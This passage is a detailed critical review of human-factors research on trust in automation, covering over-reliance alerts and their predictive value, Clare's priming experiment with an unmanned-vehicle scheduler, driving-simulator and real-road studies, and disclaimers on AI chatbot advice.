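When the reminder to check appeared alone, estimated trust did not change on 21 of 26 overtrust steps. Ding and colleagues call the warning largely inert. That may be right, but the estimate could also stay the same if a user checked the answer because of the reminder, found it sound and accepted it. The gap between estimated trust and the chatbot's score did narrow on all six overtrust steps where the observer had the chatbot correct a flawed answer, because the chatbot's score rose. On three of those steps, the user's estimated trust rose too.

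The study had no group without warnings, and the observer chose when to intervene. Ding and colleagues therefore present it as a test of how the system runs, not of whether it improves calibration.

### When half of the alerts are wrong

As with the airport scanner, even an accurate detector of over-reliance can produce many false alerts if over-reliance is uncommon. A detector might sound in 90% of the periods when the operator relies on the automation too much and in 10% of the periods when she uses it correctly. If she over-relies in 100 periods out of 1,000, it would sound in 90 of those and in 90 of the other 900. Half of its alerts would then be correct, which is a positive predictive value of 50%.

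Such an alert can still be worth following. In the drone example, working by hand instead of using the automation raises the operator's success rate by 25 percentage points in a storm and lowers it by 15 points in good weather. If she switches to manual work whenever the alert sounds, her average success rate rises as long as more than 37.5% of alerts are correct.

| Periods of over-reliance | Correct alerts per 1,000 periods | False alerts per 1,000 periods | Positive predictive value | Average effect of obeying an alert |
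|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | +17 points |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | +5 points |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | −2 points |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | −9 points |

Alerts can become counterproductive once they have reduced the operator's over-reliance. If she over-relies in 5% of periods instead of 10%, most of the alerts she still receives will be false, and obeying them all will make her results slightly worse.

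Waiting for repeated evidence reduces false cues if the detector's errors are independent. Under Okamura and Yamada's rule, a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each choice becomes a 1.9% chance of a false cue. If real over-reliance lasts for at least three choices, the positive predictive value rises from 50% to 84%. Waiting does not correct persistent errors, such as those of a system that overestimates an operator's manual skill and so misjudges her in the same way at every inspection.

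False alerts also change how people respond to later ones. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) examines "compliance", which means acting on an alert, separately from "reliance", which here has the narrow sense of taking no precautions when the system indicates that all is well. In principle, compliance should depend on the system's positive predictive value, and reliance in this sense on its negative predictive value.

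Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. In the aided trials, each image was preceded by a red cue, which indicated that the digit was present, or a green cue, which indicated that it was absent. The students also worked without cues, so the experimenters could measure how much each colour changed their readiness to report the digit. Red cues were correct 90% of the time in two groups, and green cues were in the other two. Cues of the other colour were correct 75% or 95% of the time, depending on the group.

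The reliability of the red cues affected students' reliance on the green ones (p = .004). When 75% of the red cues were correct, students did not rely on the green cues at all, even though 90% of the green cues were correct. When 95% of the red cues were correct, they did. The reliability of the green cues did not significantly affect compliance with the red ones.

Wiczorek and colleagues do not report how the reliability of red cues affected compliance with those cues. They cite earlier experiments in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while missed signals reduced only reliance. They also cite Gérard and Manzey (2010), who found that compliance fell only after a fairly large drop in positive predictive value. People may therefore tolerate some false alerts before they stop acting on alerts.

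These cues concerned the images, not the students' own behaviour, but the result suggests a risk for reliance alerts. When no alert appears, the operator can assume that her current use of the automation is reasonable. If many of the alerts she sees are false, she may distrust their absence as well and begin checking plans that need no checking. Alerts that come too often cause a similar problem even when they are correct, as Forsey-Smerek's participants indicated.

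In a small online study by Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), reported in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, people at first believed a robot's misleading messages and then disregarded them. Players searched a simulated building with a robot and, after each of ten rounds, decided whether to accept its findings before seeing them. One robot did well in every round but began saying after the third that it would have trouble identifying targets, and the number of players who trusted it fell from 23 to 13. Another did badly in every round but apologised and promised to improve, and the number rose from 10 to 18. In both cases, players began ignoring the messages after two rounds. Perkins and colleagues call these results preliminary and report no significance tests.

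### Trusting the alert

An alert about reliance is itself automated, so the operator can trust it too much or too little. An operator who obeys every alert has moved her overtrust from the scheduler to the detector, while one who ignores them all gets no benefit from the detector, however accurate it is. One of the participants who commented on Fukuchi and Yamada's confidence ratings found them unreliable, and the researchers suggest adding further cues to calibrate trust in the ratings. But those cues could also be wrong, so the operator would have to decide how much to trust them.

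Designers can stop this regress by telling the operator, before the task, the alerts' measured positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. The detector can be imperfect as long as she knows its record and its errors differ from her own. However, the figure will go out of date if the alerts make over-reliance less common.

A system that can reliably detect when the operator would do better than the automation could also decide which of them does the task. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students did worse than they would have by following the cues every time. Leaving the choice to the operator makes sense if she has information that the system lacks, such as a view of the road or knowledge of her own fatigue. An alert should then prompt her to use that information, not simply to switch to manual work.

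A forced pause does this without requiring much trust in the detector. When laypeople's trust in an assistant was above 8 out of 10, Srinivasan and Thomason made some of them wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. Their decisions improved, although they had received no new information. A false alert delays the operator but doesn't push her towards the wrong choice. The detector whose alerts are false half the time would cause 180 pauses in 1,000 periods, or 30 minutes of waiting, 15 of them unnecessary.

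## Experiments that compare advance priming with information during the task

Most researchers have tested primes and alerts in separate experiments, with different automation and different measures, so their results can't show which works better. At MIT, Clare tried to influence operators both before and during the task. Some operators read former users' opinions of an automated scheduler before their missions, and all of them saw a live plot of their progress with a benchmark during the missions.

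The benchmark that Clare calls "real-time priming" was a line that stayed on the screen for the whole mission, whatever the scheduler or the operator was doing. Clare used it to change how much operators expected the vehicles to achieve. It was not an in-task alert, and it included no advice to trust the scheduler more or less.

### Two missions with an imperfect scheduler

Forty-eight students and researchers, average age 23, each ran two 20-minute simulated missions. They supervised four unmanned vehicles, one of them armed, which searched for ten moving targets. Only the scheduler could assign vehicles to tasks, but operators could add search tasks where they wanted coverage and ask it for a new plan. They also identified targets, answered chat messages and approved attacks when the rules of engagement, which changed every five minutes, allowed it. The main measure of performance was the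 share of the area the vehicles had searched by the end.

In a comparison mission, an operator who always obeyed the scheduler covered 56.2% of the area. Participants averaged 63.0% and covered more than the obedient operator in 80 of their 96 missions, so the scheduler deserved less than complete trust. They covered less in the other 16 missions, so intervening could also reduce coverage.

Before the missions, 16 operators read a positive passage about the scheduler, 16 read a negative one and 16 read neither. Each passage contained one statistic and six quotes from people who had used the scheduler in an earlier experiment. The positive passage was mostly about speed and ease of use. Its statistic was that 87% of users had found the scheduler fast enough, and one user called the system "easy to use and intuitive to work with". The negative passage was mostly about the scheduler's decisions.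 Its statistic was that 53% of users had disagreed with the scheduler's plans, and one user complained of "obviously poor decisions". The passages could both be true of the same scheduler, and neither included the share of its plans that were poor.

During the missions, a blue line on the plot showed how much area the vehicles had covered, and a red line showed the benchmark. Clare told operators that the red line was the average of previous users. For half of the operators, it ended at 53.2% of the area, which was actually the average of a low-scoring group. For the other half, it ended at 76.6%, the average of a high-scoring group. Eight operators received each combination of passage and benchmark. In one of each operator's two missions, the blue line lagged by 120 seconds.

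After a 15-minute practice session, operators first rated their trust in the scheduler from 1 to 7. During the missions, a small window prompted them every two minutes to rate their trust, how well the system was performing and how well they expected it to perform. At the end, they completed the twelve-statement trust questionnaire.

### What the quotes changed

| | Negative quotes | No quotes | Positive quotes |
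|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after practice (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.44 | 6.19 |
| Average trust during missions (1–7) | 4.46 | 4.82 | 5.54 |
| Area covered | 62.9% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Targets found | 86.6% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Mistaken attacks per mission | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

During the missions, operators who had read the positive quotes gave trust ratings 24.2% higher than those who had read the negative ones (p < .001) and 14.9% higher than those who had read none (p = .009). The negative quotes did not significantly change trust compared with no quotes, either after practice (p = .42) or during the missions (p = .30). *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015), The Psychologist's summary of the experiment, describes negative priming as lowering trust, but trust was significantly lower only in comparison with the positive group.

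The data are too imprecise to establish Clare's suggestion that operators may trust automation more because of what other people say about it, but trust it less only after working with it themselves. During the missions, the negative group's average trust was 0.36 points below that of the group without quotes. With 16 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of about one point, which would be larger than the 0.72-point rise after the positive quotes.

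The tests on the mission ratings also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat each operator's two missions as if different people had run them. If each operator counts once, the gap between the positive and negative groups is still at least 2.8 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of about 2, but the gap between the positive group and the group without quotes could be as small as 1.8 standard errors. The ratings after practice don't have this problem, because each operator gave only one. They also show more trust after positive quotes than after none (p = .010).

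The quotes did not significantly affect area coverage (p = .98). Clare's model of trust had predicted that the negative group would cover about 8 percentage points more than the positive group, but the observed difference was only 0.5 points. The data narrowly rule out an 8-point advantage but not a 5-point one. Across all 48 operators, the groups also did not differ significantly in how busy they were, how often they clicked the mouse or how long they spent on new plans. The ratings could therefore reflect what operators thought Clare wanted to hear.

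Clare gives another argument for setting trust early. In the 17 missions with the best coverage, which averaged 75.6%, operators' trust started lower and stayed about the same. In the 15 with the worst coverage, which averaged 49.6%, trust started higher and fell to a similar level. Clare infers that the low scorers learned the scheduler's limits too late. But the poor coverage may have caused the fall in trust, since operators who watch their vehicles cover little ground have a reason to lose trust. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence on whether initial trust affects coverage, and those groups covered the same area although their trust differed from the start.

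The quotes made a significant difference to only one measure of performance, mistaken attacks. Operators destroyed a friendly target or attacked when the rules forbade it in 14 of the 96 missions, and 11 of those missions belonged to the negative group. Clare thinks the most likely cause is a lack of spare attention, which might have led operators to miss or misread a rule. The negative group took an average of 20 seconds to answer a chat message in the fifth minute and 27 seconds in the eleventh, compared with 12 and 18 seconds for the positive group.

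Other results fit this explanation less well. The group without quotes was just as slow in the eleventh minute but made few such mistakes. The three groups also did not differ significantly in how much of the time they were busy or in how heavy they found the workload. It is also unclear how many people were involved. Each operator ran two missions and may have misunderstood the rules in both, so the 11 missions could have come from as few as six people. Even so, a designer who wants to lower operators' trust with discouraging remarks should check that other parts of the job do not suffer.

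### What the benchmark changed

Coverage did not differ significantly between the high and low benchmarks (63.2% and 62.8%, p = .96), and neither did average trust during the missions (4.81 and 5.08, p = .40). Clare had expected operators with the high benchmark to feel that the vehicles were falling short, and so to trust the scheduler less, intervene more and cover more ground.

Operators with the high line also reported lower expectations of the system than those with the low line (5.36 versus 5.73, p = .03), the reverse of what Clare intended. He attributes this to frustration. Chance may also have contributed, since the group with the low line included more frequent video game players, who generally reported higher expectations.

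The clearest effect was on operators' confidence in their own performance. Their ratings after each mission, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 30% lower with the high line (2.0 against 2.9, p < .001). In written comments, 79% of the operators with the high line mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the others. One operator reported giving up on the plot because the blue line was always below the red one.

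A red line above the blue one shows an operator that she is behind, but not why. The scheduler may be planning badly, she may be giving it poor search tasks, or the target may be out of reach for most people, as the 76.6% target was. If operators weigh trust against self-confidence, as in Gao and Lee's model, an operator who loses a little trust in the scheduler and a lot of confidence in herself should rely on the scheduler more, which is the opposite of what Clare wanted.

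The quotes changed trust and the benchmark didn't, but this does not show that messages work better before a task than during it, because the two also differed in content. The quotes were about the scheduler, while the benchmark was about the combined result of the scheduler and the operator.

The delay in the blue line was the only manipulation that varied the timing of information while keeping its content the same. With the delay, operators correctly relabelled 52.6% of the unidentified targets they had found, compared with 71.4% without it (p = .002). The reason is unclear, because the information they needed for relabelling came through the chat window, not the plot. Average coverage was higher with the delay, at 65.1% against 60.8%. Clare reports no significant effect on coverage (p = .49), but his test adjusted for a questionnaire on how people reflect on their own thinking. Without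 that adjustment, and with the missions treated as independent, the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors. If the difference is real, seeing results at once may have led operators to react to every dip. Most operators could also see on the map which areas the vehicles had searched recently, so the delay never completely hid the vehicles' progress from them.

During a task, operators can also learn how reliable automation is by seeing outcomes, without any message. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018), the automation warns people about phishing messages. The "gap" is between being told a warning system's reliability and learning it from use. *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* separates the two by varying whether people are told the aid's true reliability and, independently, whether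 they get feedback on their choices. This design can show whether a stated figure still matters once people see results, which Clare's design could not do because his quotes contained no reliability figure.

### The result for frequent gamers

The best-known result of Clare's experiment is that frequent gamers who had read the negative quotes performed 10% better than those who had read the positive ones. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) attribute this advantage to a more appropriate level of initial trust and describe the effect of priming on performance as substantial.

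The result concerns 18 people who played at least once a week. Five of them had read the negative quotes, six the positive quotes and seven neither. Average coverage was 66.0% after the negative quotes and 59.6% after the positive ones, a difference of 6.4 percentage points, or about 10% of the lower figure. This difference was not significant at the conventional level (p = .086). The difference was significant among gamers who had the low benchmark (p = .046), but that comparison involves only four people in each group.

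Here too, the statistical tests treat each mission, rather than each person, as a separate observation. If each person's two missions had very similar results, the data from 11 people would be compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points after negative quotes to a gain of about 18 points.

Clare also decided after the experiment to analyze gamers separately. He had sensible reasons, since frequent players were less busy during the missions and were unevenly distributed between the two benchmarks. But he had also recorded participants' age, military experience, television habits and several other characteristics, and dividing 48 people in many ways will sometimes produce a difference by chance. The uneven distribution matters less than the small number of gamers, because four of the five with negative quotes and four of the six with positive quotes had the low benchmark, and the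 benchmark had no detectable effect on coverage.

Judging from the averages for the whole experiment, participants who were not frequent gamers showed the opposite pattern, covering about 61.5% after negative quotes and 64.1% after positive ones. Clare found no significant effect of the quotes on their performance, and the difference may well be chance. But a designer who takes the gamers' 6.4-point gain from negative quotes at face value would, by the same reasoning, also expect a 2.6-point loss for everyone else, who made up most of the sample.

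The negative quotes also probably did not lower gamers' initial trust. After practice, gamers who had read positive quotes gave trust ratings 19.1% higher than those who had read negative quotes and 22.8% higher than those who had read none. The negative group must therefore have started with about 3% more trust than the group without quotes. During the missions, its trust was about 8% lower, but not significantly so. Much of the difference in trust came from the positive quotes, so the 10% difference in performance may partly reflect the harm they did by raising trust.

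The best support for a real effect is that the gamers' behaviour changed in the expected direction. After negative quotes they asked for new plans more often than after positive ones (p = .015) and created more search tasks (p = .036). The number of mouse clicks, which Clare analysed only afterwards, shows a similar contrast:

| Mouse clicks per mission | Negative quotes | No quotes | Positive quotes |
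|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent gamers | 381 | 299 | 277 |
| Others | 348 | 368 | 343 |

These clicks don't follow the trust ratings closely. Gamers given negative quotes made many more clicks than gamers given none, although their trust was not significantly different. Gamers given positive quotes trusted the scheduler much more than those given none but made only slightly fewer clicks. The negative quotes may have given gamers a hint about how to play. A former user wrote of having to "trick" the scheduler into doing things, and adding search tasks to steer the vehicles is one such trick. People used to learning a game's controls might use the hint without trusting the scheduler any less.

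Gamers gave higher trust ratings than other participants, and Clare and his co-authors conclude from this that gamers are prone to overtrust. But higher trust isn't necessarily excessive, and frequent players covered about as much area as everyone else (the correlation between playing and coverage was 0.008). The experiment can't show whether their trust was reasonable or whether they trusted too much and made up for it with quicker reactions.

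### Whether the effect of the quotes faded

The three groups' scores on the final questionnaire did not differ significantly (p = .37), so Clare concludes that the effects of priming did not last and suggests repeating primes during missions. This conclusion compares answers on two different scales, because the earlier ratings came from a single question about trust in the scheduler and the final score came from the twelve-statement questionnaire.

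Dividing each gap by the typical spread of scores within the groups, the standard deviation, makes the measures easier to compare:

| Measure | Positive group minus negative group | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating after practice (1–7) | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| Average trust rating during missions (1–7) | 1.08 | 1.0 |
| Final questionnaire (−28 to 44) | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The final questionnaire scores were still in the order expected from the quotes: 9.3 after negative quotes, 14.1 after none and 15.3 after positive ones. With 16 people in each group, the true gap between the positive and negative groups could be anything from slightly below zero to about 1.1 standard deviations, so the effect may have been as large at the end as during the missions.

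The two measures on the same scale show that the gaps between the groups did not fade. From practice to the missions, experience lowered average trust by 0.67 points in the negative group, 0.62 in the group without quotes and 0.65 in the positive group. If the gap between the positive and negative groups had shrunk steadily to nothing by the end of the second mission, it would have averaged about 0.5 points during the missions, but it averaged 1.08.

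An average over 40 minutes can hide a sudden change near the end. Operators rated their trust every two minutes, so comparing the gap at the first and last ratings would test for this directly. Clare reports that the gamers' trust fell over time, both in those who had read positive quotes and in those who had read negative ones, and that it was significantly higher overall in the positive group (p = .003).

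The persistence does not necessarily contradict the counting model, because operators seldom learned whether another plan would have done better. Some operators wrote that they lost trust whenever a vehicle took a path they had not expected, though such a path was not necessarily bad. Quotes about poor decisions might also affect how an operator interprets an unexpected path. Clare did not control for any of this, and his data can't show which explanation is right.

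### A brochure or a tutor in the car

*Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) reports a driving-simulator experiment that gives a more practical comparison between advance information and help during the task. The experiment divided 38 drivers into two groups of 19. One group read an information brochure before the first session, while a digital tutor guided the other as they drove. Neither group had the tutor in the second or third session, and only 22 of the drivers took part in the third.

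Drivers had to use the automation when they thought it was safe and switch it off when it was not. In half of the situations, the car crashed if the automation stayed on. For example, the car's cameras worked badly in fog, and the car could not detect a pedestrian about to step out from behind a bus. In the other half, such as a quiet rural road with gentle curves, the automation could drive safely.

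This design separates two errors that a single measure of reliance would mix together. Drivers can leave the automation on when it is unsafe, or switch it off when it is safe. The coefficients that Boelhouwer and colleagues report for their statistical model imply the following rates:

| Session | Unsafe but left on, tutor | Unsafe but left on, brochure | Safe but switched off, tutor | Safe but switched off, brochure |
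|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 27% | 38% | 37% |
| Second | 13% | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| Third | 6% | 12% | 25% | 25% |

The odds of relying on the automation wrongly rather than correctly were about 1.8 times as high in the brochure group as in the tutor group (p = .03). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched it off needlessly (p = .82). The tutor therefore seems to have helped drivers recognise the dangerous situations without making them warier in general. A discouraging remark about the car would probably have made drivers rely on the automation wrongly less often but switch it off needlessly more often.

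The size of the advantage is uncertain, since the odds ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.06 and 3.02. The model also assumes the same ratio in all three sessions, so it can't show whether the advantage shrank between the first session, when the tutor was there to help, and the other two, when drivers had to remember what they had learned.

For the later sessions, the tutor's guidance was also information given before the task. Unlike the brochure, it was given while drivers were in the situations it concerned. A driver who has only read that cameras work badly in fog still has to recognise how much fog is too much, while one who has just driven into fog with a tutor has seen an example. The tutor group also had more help overall, so the extra practice and attention may explain part of the result. A brochure followed by a first session with the same explanations after each situation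 would be a stricter comparison.

Drivers later encountered another stretch of fog and several new situations, including a broken-down car in the middle of the road and an emergency vehicle running a red light. To perform well in the new situations, they would have to apply what they had learned about the automation's limits to cases that the first session had not covered. This ability is more useful for calibration than remembering a list of warnings, because no brochure or tutor can cover every situation a driver will encounter.

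### A general disclaimer or marked words

AI chatbots often display a standing notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice is worded generally, like a prime, but it appears during the task. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a disclaimer with a more specific cue. Both appeared on the screen with the answer, so the experiment varied the content of the message but not its timing.

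Four hundred people each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two glass jars. They answered alone, then saw advice, sometimes good and sometimes bad, that the language model GPT-4o had written in advance, and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus both before and after the advice.

One group saw the advice alone. A second saw it with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. A third saw it with the words the model was uncertain about highlighted. A fourth received guidance that did not state the answer directly, so they had to work it out themselves.

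Bo and colleagues found that the three interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate, because people also followed good advice less often. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people disagree with the advice they receive, which is right for 50 of them and wrong for the other 50. Without a warning, 40 accept the right advice and 30 accept the wrong advice, so 60 people make the correct choice. With a warning, 30 accept the right advice and 20 accept the wrong advice. Over-reliance has fallen by a third, but the number of correct choices is still 60.

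The disclaimer was the only intervention that improved appropriate reliance, and it did so only for the logic questions. The highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinions of the advice, even though it was specific to each answer and the disclaimer was always the same. This may be because a language model's uncertainty about a word is different from uncertainty about the argument. The model may assign similar probabilities to two synonyms in a sound explanation, and a high probability to the words of a false conclusion. People who take the highlighted words for probable mistakes will then check the wrong places.

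The disclaimer helped with logic but not with jars, perhaps because people can check an answer about logic by rereading the text and testing each step. A photograph of a jar doesn't show all the beans, so people prompted to verify an estimate can only trust the advice less. With only two questions of each type, though, the difference might also come from the particular questions.

The guidance without a direct answer led people to rely on themselves more appropriately in both tasks, but it took significantly longer to read and use. An operator supervising four vehicles would therefore have less time to attend to the other three.

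Bo and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were, and in some conditions confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer improved this for people who relied on the advice, again only on the logic questions. A system that uses an operator's confidence to time its alerts could therefore fail to alert her when she most needs help.

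## How long priming effects last

The operators in Clare's study worked for 40 minutes, and the trust gap between those who had read praise for the automation and those who had read complaints about it showed no clear sign of closing. Most primes have to work for much longer. A car manual, for example, may have to influence a driver's trust for years.

Whether a prime has worn off depends on what one measures. Two operators who heard different things about the scheduler may come to rate it equally but still differ in how often they check its plans, or the reverse. Even after both differences disappear, the prime's consequences may remain, such as the loss of a vehicle on one operator's first morning because she had heard that the scheduler never failed.

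### Within one session

At Ulm University, 47 people took a simulated motorway drive in a highly automated car, which overtook other vehicles by itself while they played a game on a tablet. For 23 of them, the car malfunctioned partway through and entered a "safe mode", in which it pulls over and stops. Twelve of the 23 had learned before the drive that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. They also knew in detail how the car would respond, and had been through such a stop during practice. The other 11 knew only that the car had a safe mode. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the drive and eight times during it, using a shortened version of the twelve-statement questionnaire.

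| | Start of drive | Just before malfunction | Just after | Next rating | End of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and practice | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Neither | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |

Trust fell by 0.47 points in the group without the explanation and by 0.08 in the group with it. Only the group without it showed a statistically significant dip and recovery, but that alone doesn't establish that the explanation helped, because one result can reach significance and the other miss it by chance. The reported statistics imply that the two dips differed by about 1.6 standard errors, somewhat short of the usual significance threshold of about 2.

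The explanation did not detectably lower trust at the start of the drive, when ratings across all 47 people averaged 5.19 with it and 5.33 without it (p = .63). If the explanation had a real effect, it appeared only when the car failed and had largely gone by the end of the drive. Similar ratings while the automation is working normally are therefore weak evidence that a prime has worn off, since operators may still draw on it when something goes wrong.

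In an earlier experiment at Ulm, all 31 participants had experienced a stop in practice, but nobody had told them why it happened. Among the 16 who then had a malfunction on the main drive, trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 and returned to 5.74 at the next rating. Their trust fell at least as much as that of the unprepared drivers in the later experiment, so the explanation, rather than the practice, may have protected trust. The comparison is loose because the two drives differed in other ways.

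The earlier experiment also included take-over requests, in which the car asks the driver to take control in a situation it cannot handle. Trust dipped from about 5.5 to 5.3 after the first request and then recovered. After the second, it fell from about 5.9 to 5.5 and then to 5.3, and the session ended before anyone could see whether it would recover.

Lucas and colleagues argue that a machine can regain a user's trust after an error, but not the user's original blind faith. The Ulm ratings neither confirm nor refute this. Trust returned to its earlier level after the malfunction, but it had started at around 5 out of 7, which is too low to count as blind faith, and the malfunction had ended with the car safely at the roadside.

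Drivers in an experiment on a real motorway had less opportunity to see their car fail. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) taught 90 people around Washington, DC to use a Cadillac that could steer and control its own speed but needed constant supervision. Some learned about the system under the name "DriveAssist", in materials that stressed its limits, and others under the name "AutonoDrive", in materials that stressed what it could do. Both versions contained the same safety information and no false statements, but the AutonoDrive video showed a driver smiling with her hands behind her head, while the DriveAssist video showed her with her hands in her lap, near the wheel.

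Before driving, participants judged whether the system would control the car unaided in each of 18 situations. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in seven of them. Everyone then used the system for about 35 minutes on a road with light traffic and wide shoulders, and answered the same questions again. After the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in five of the situations.

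Singer and Jenness had expected the groups to move closer together, and the number of significant differences fell from seven to five. That drop is weak evidence that the gap narrowed, because a difference that just misses the significance threshold is counted as no difference. It is safer to conclude that half an hour of driving did not remove the effect of the materials.

The drive also made both groups more confident in the system, sometimes wrongly, and every significant change in their answers was in that direction. The share of DriveAssist drivers who believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve when its set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%. AutonoDrive drivers became more confident that the system could cope with heavy snow, although they had driven in Maryland between August and October. An uneventful drive seems to have raised their confidence even in conditions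 they had not encountered. Even if the two groups' answers had converged completely, both groups might well have trusted the system too much.

The name and the emphasis changed what drivers thought the car could do, but 88 of the 90 still understood before setting off that they had to watch the road throughout. The differences in driving behaviour that Singer and Jenness highlight in their summary are between forms of training. Drivers who had ridden along on a demonstration kept their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals the most, and were the least likely to respond promptly when the car handed back control without warning.

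### Over several days

A false reliability figure is a cleaner test than a change of emphasis, because the experimenter knows exactly how wrong the figure is. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told each group that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. Participants used the aid while doing two tasks at once, for two days in one experiment and four days in another.

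At the start, people expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. The two false figures, 90% and 60%, were equally far from its true reliability. After the first day, the estimates of people told 90% no longer differed significantly from the true figure, but people told 60% kept underestimating the aid until the end of both experiments.

The counting model described earlier can't easily explain this. If people give successes and failures equal weight, both errors should shrink at the same rate. If they count each failure double, someone told 60% will stay at 60%, because 0.75 / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.60. But someone told 90% should drop past 75% and keep falling towards 60%, and there was no detectable sign of that in four days.

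Perhaps the low figure made people look out for errors. In 200 trials, this aid succeeds 150 times and fails 50 times. An operator who notices every failure but only half of the successes will count 75 successes and 50 failures, a success rate of 60%. That matches the figure she heard beforehand, so her experience will seem to confirm it. An operator who expects the aid to do well and notices successes and failures equally will estimate 75%. This is a guess, but it would explain why a false figure that is too low is harder to correct than one that is too high.

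The groups used the aid in much the same way, even though their opinions of it continued to differ. The false figures may still have been harmful, because the same mistaken beliefs could lead to different choices in a task that people do better by hand.

Use of the aid generally stayed the same or increased with experience. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 people tracked a moving target and detected threats with the help of an imperfect aid. Over the four quarters of the experiment, they acted on its alerts more, relied on its silences more and scored higher. People seem to rely more on an aid as they get used to it, whatever they heard first, and this increase is easily mistaken for the fading of a negative prime. To tell whether a prime has faded, an experimenter has to compare differently primed groups at the same stage of practice.

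### Over weeks

Beggiato and Krems followed 51 drivers for six weeks in a study published in 2013 and also reported in the doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. Each person drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and adjusts it to keep a distance from the car ahead. Drivers sometimes had to intervene because the system's sensors could not handle every situation.

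One group of 17 had read a correct description of the system, a second had read an idealised one that left out the system's problems, and a third had read one that added problems which never occurred. While driving, everyone also worked on a visual task on a screen. The researchers used the task's completion rate to measure how alert drivers were to possible problems, because drivers who expected trouble should have paused the task.

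| Description | Beliefs about the system | Trust over three drives | Attention to possible problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Stayed realistic | Rose steadily | Put the screen task aside from the start |
| Problems left out | Became more realistic | Fell steadily | Put it aside only after meeting a problem |
| False problems added | Became more realistic | Started lower, then rose steadily | Less wary of the false problems by the second drive |

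The three groups' beliefs about the system converged, and their behaviour largely did too, but their trust did not. The drivers who had read the most favourable description finished with the lowest trust, although by then they knew roughly as much about the system as the others. A researcher who asked only about the system's abilities might have concluded that the false description no longer mattered, even though its effect on trust was growing.

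These results differ from those of Barg-Walkow and Rogers, where the effect of the discouraging figure lasted and that of the encouraging one faded without obvious harm. Here, drivers recovered from the discouraging description, and the encouraging one damaged trust. The content of the primes may explain the difference. Someone told that an aid is 90% reliable expects it to fail one time in ten, so a failure doesn't contradict what she was told. But if a description mentions no problems, the first problem contradicts it, and the driver may then wonder what else the description left out.

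The discouraging primes also differed in how easily experience could disprove them. A driver who has read that the system fails in a certain situation can meet that situation and see that nothing goes wrong, whereas no single trial can disprove the claim that an aid is right 60% of the time. If this explanation is correct, operators can correct a mistaken warning more easily when it is specific, which is another reason to prefer specific warnings to general ones.

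In a later study on real roads, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), fifteen drivers read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Trust changed most during the first drives and levelled off after the fifth, or about three and a half hours of driving. All the drivers received the same description, so the study shows how long trust takes to settle but not how long a prime lasts. It does suggest that explanations are most useful in the first few hours.

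It also found that limitations drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their understanding of the system. In the simulator, the same process had improved drivers' understanding by removing warnings about problems that didn't exist. Drivers can't tell these cases apart, because a false warning and a true warning about a rare danger both describe something they have never experienced.

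If a limitation matters on one trip in 200, about 61% of drivers will not encounter it in their first 100 trips. By then, many of them may have forgotten the only sentence in the manual that warned them about it.

There is much less evidence about how long these effects last with AI assistants. People use assistants at work for months, but Bo and colleagues, and Srinivasan and Thomason, measured the effects of disclaimers and counter-explanations while participants worked through a short set of problems. Those experiments can't show whether a notice still has an effect after someone has seen it every day for six months. The driving results may not apply to assistants, because a cruise control's limits stay much the same from month to month, whereas a provider can replace the model behind an assistant. The user's experience with the old model may then mislead her about the new one.

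### Consequences that outlast the difference in trust

Drivers who had read the idealised description learned about the cruise control's problems by encountering them. This does little harm in a simulator, but on a road the first encounter may cause a crash before the driver has learned to anticipate the problem.

In an experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), which Singer and Jenness describe, drivers read material designed either to raise or to lower their trust in a simulated automated car, then went through three situations in which they might have to take over. Those who had read the trust-raising material spent more time looking at another task and were less likely to intervene when the car's performance was doubtful. When safety depended on taking over, they responded more slowly and were more likely to crash.

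The harm from a short-lived prime depends on how often dangerous situations arise before trust settles. If trust takes five drives to settle, and one drive in 100 involves a situation the car cannot handle, a new driver has about a 5% chance of facing one in that time. The driver may find that risk acceptable, but a manufacturer with 10,000 new customers should expect about 490 of them to face such a situation, and the number who crash may depend partly on how much the brochure led them to trust the car.

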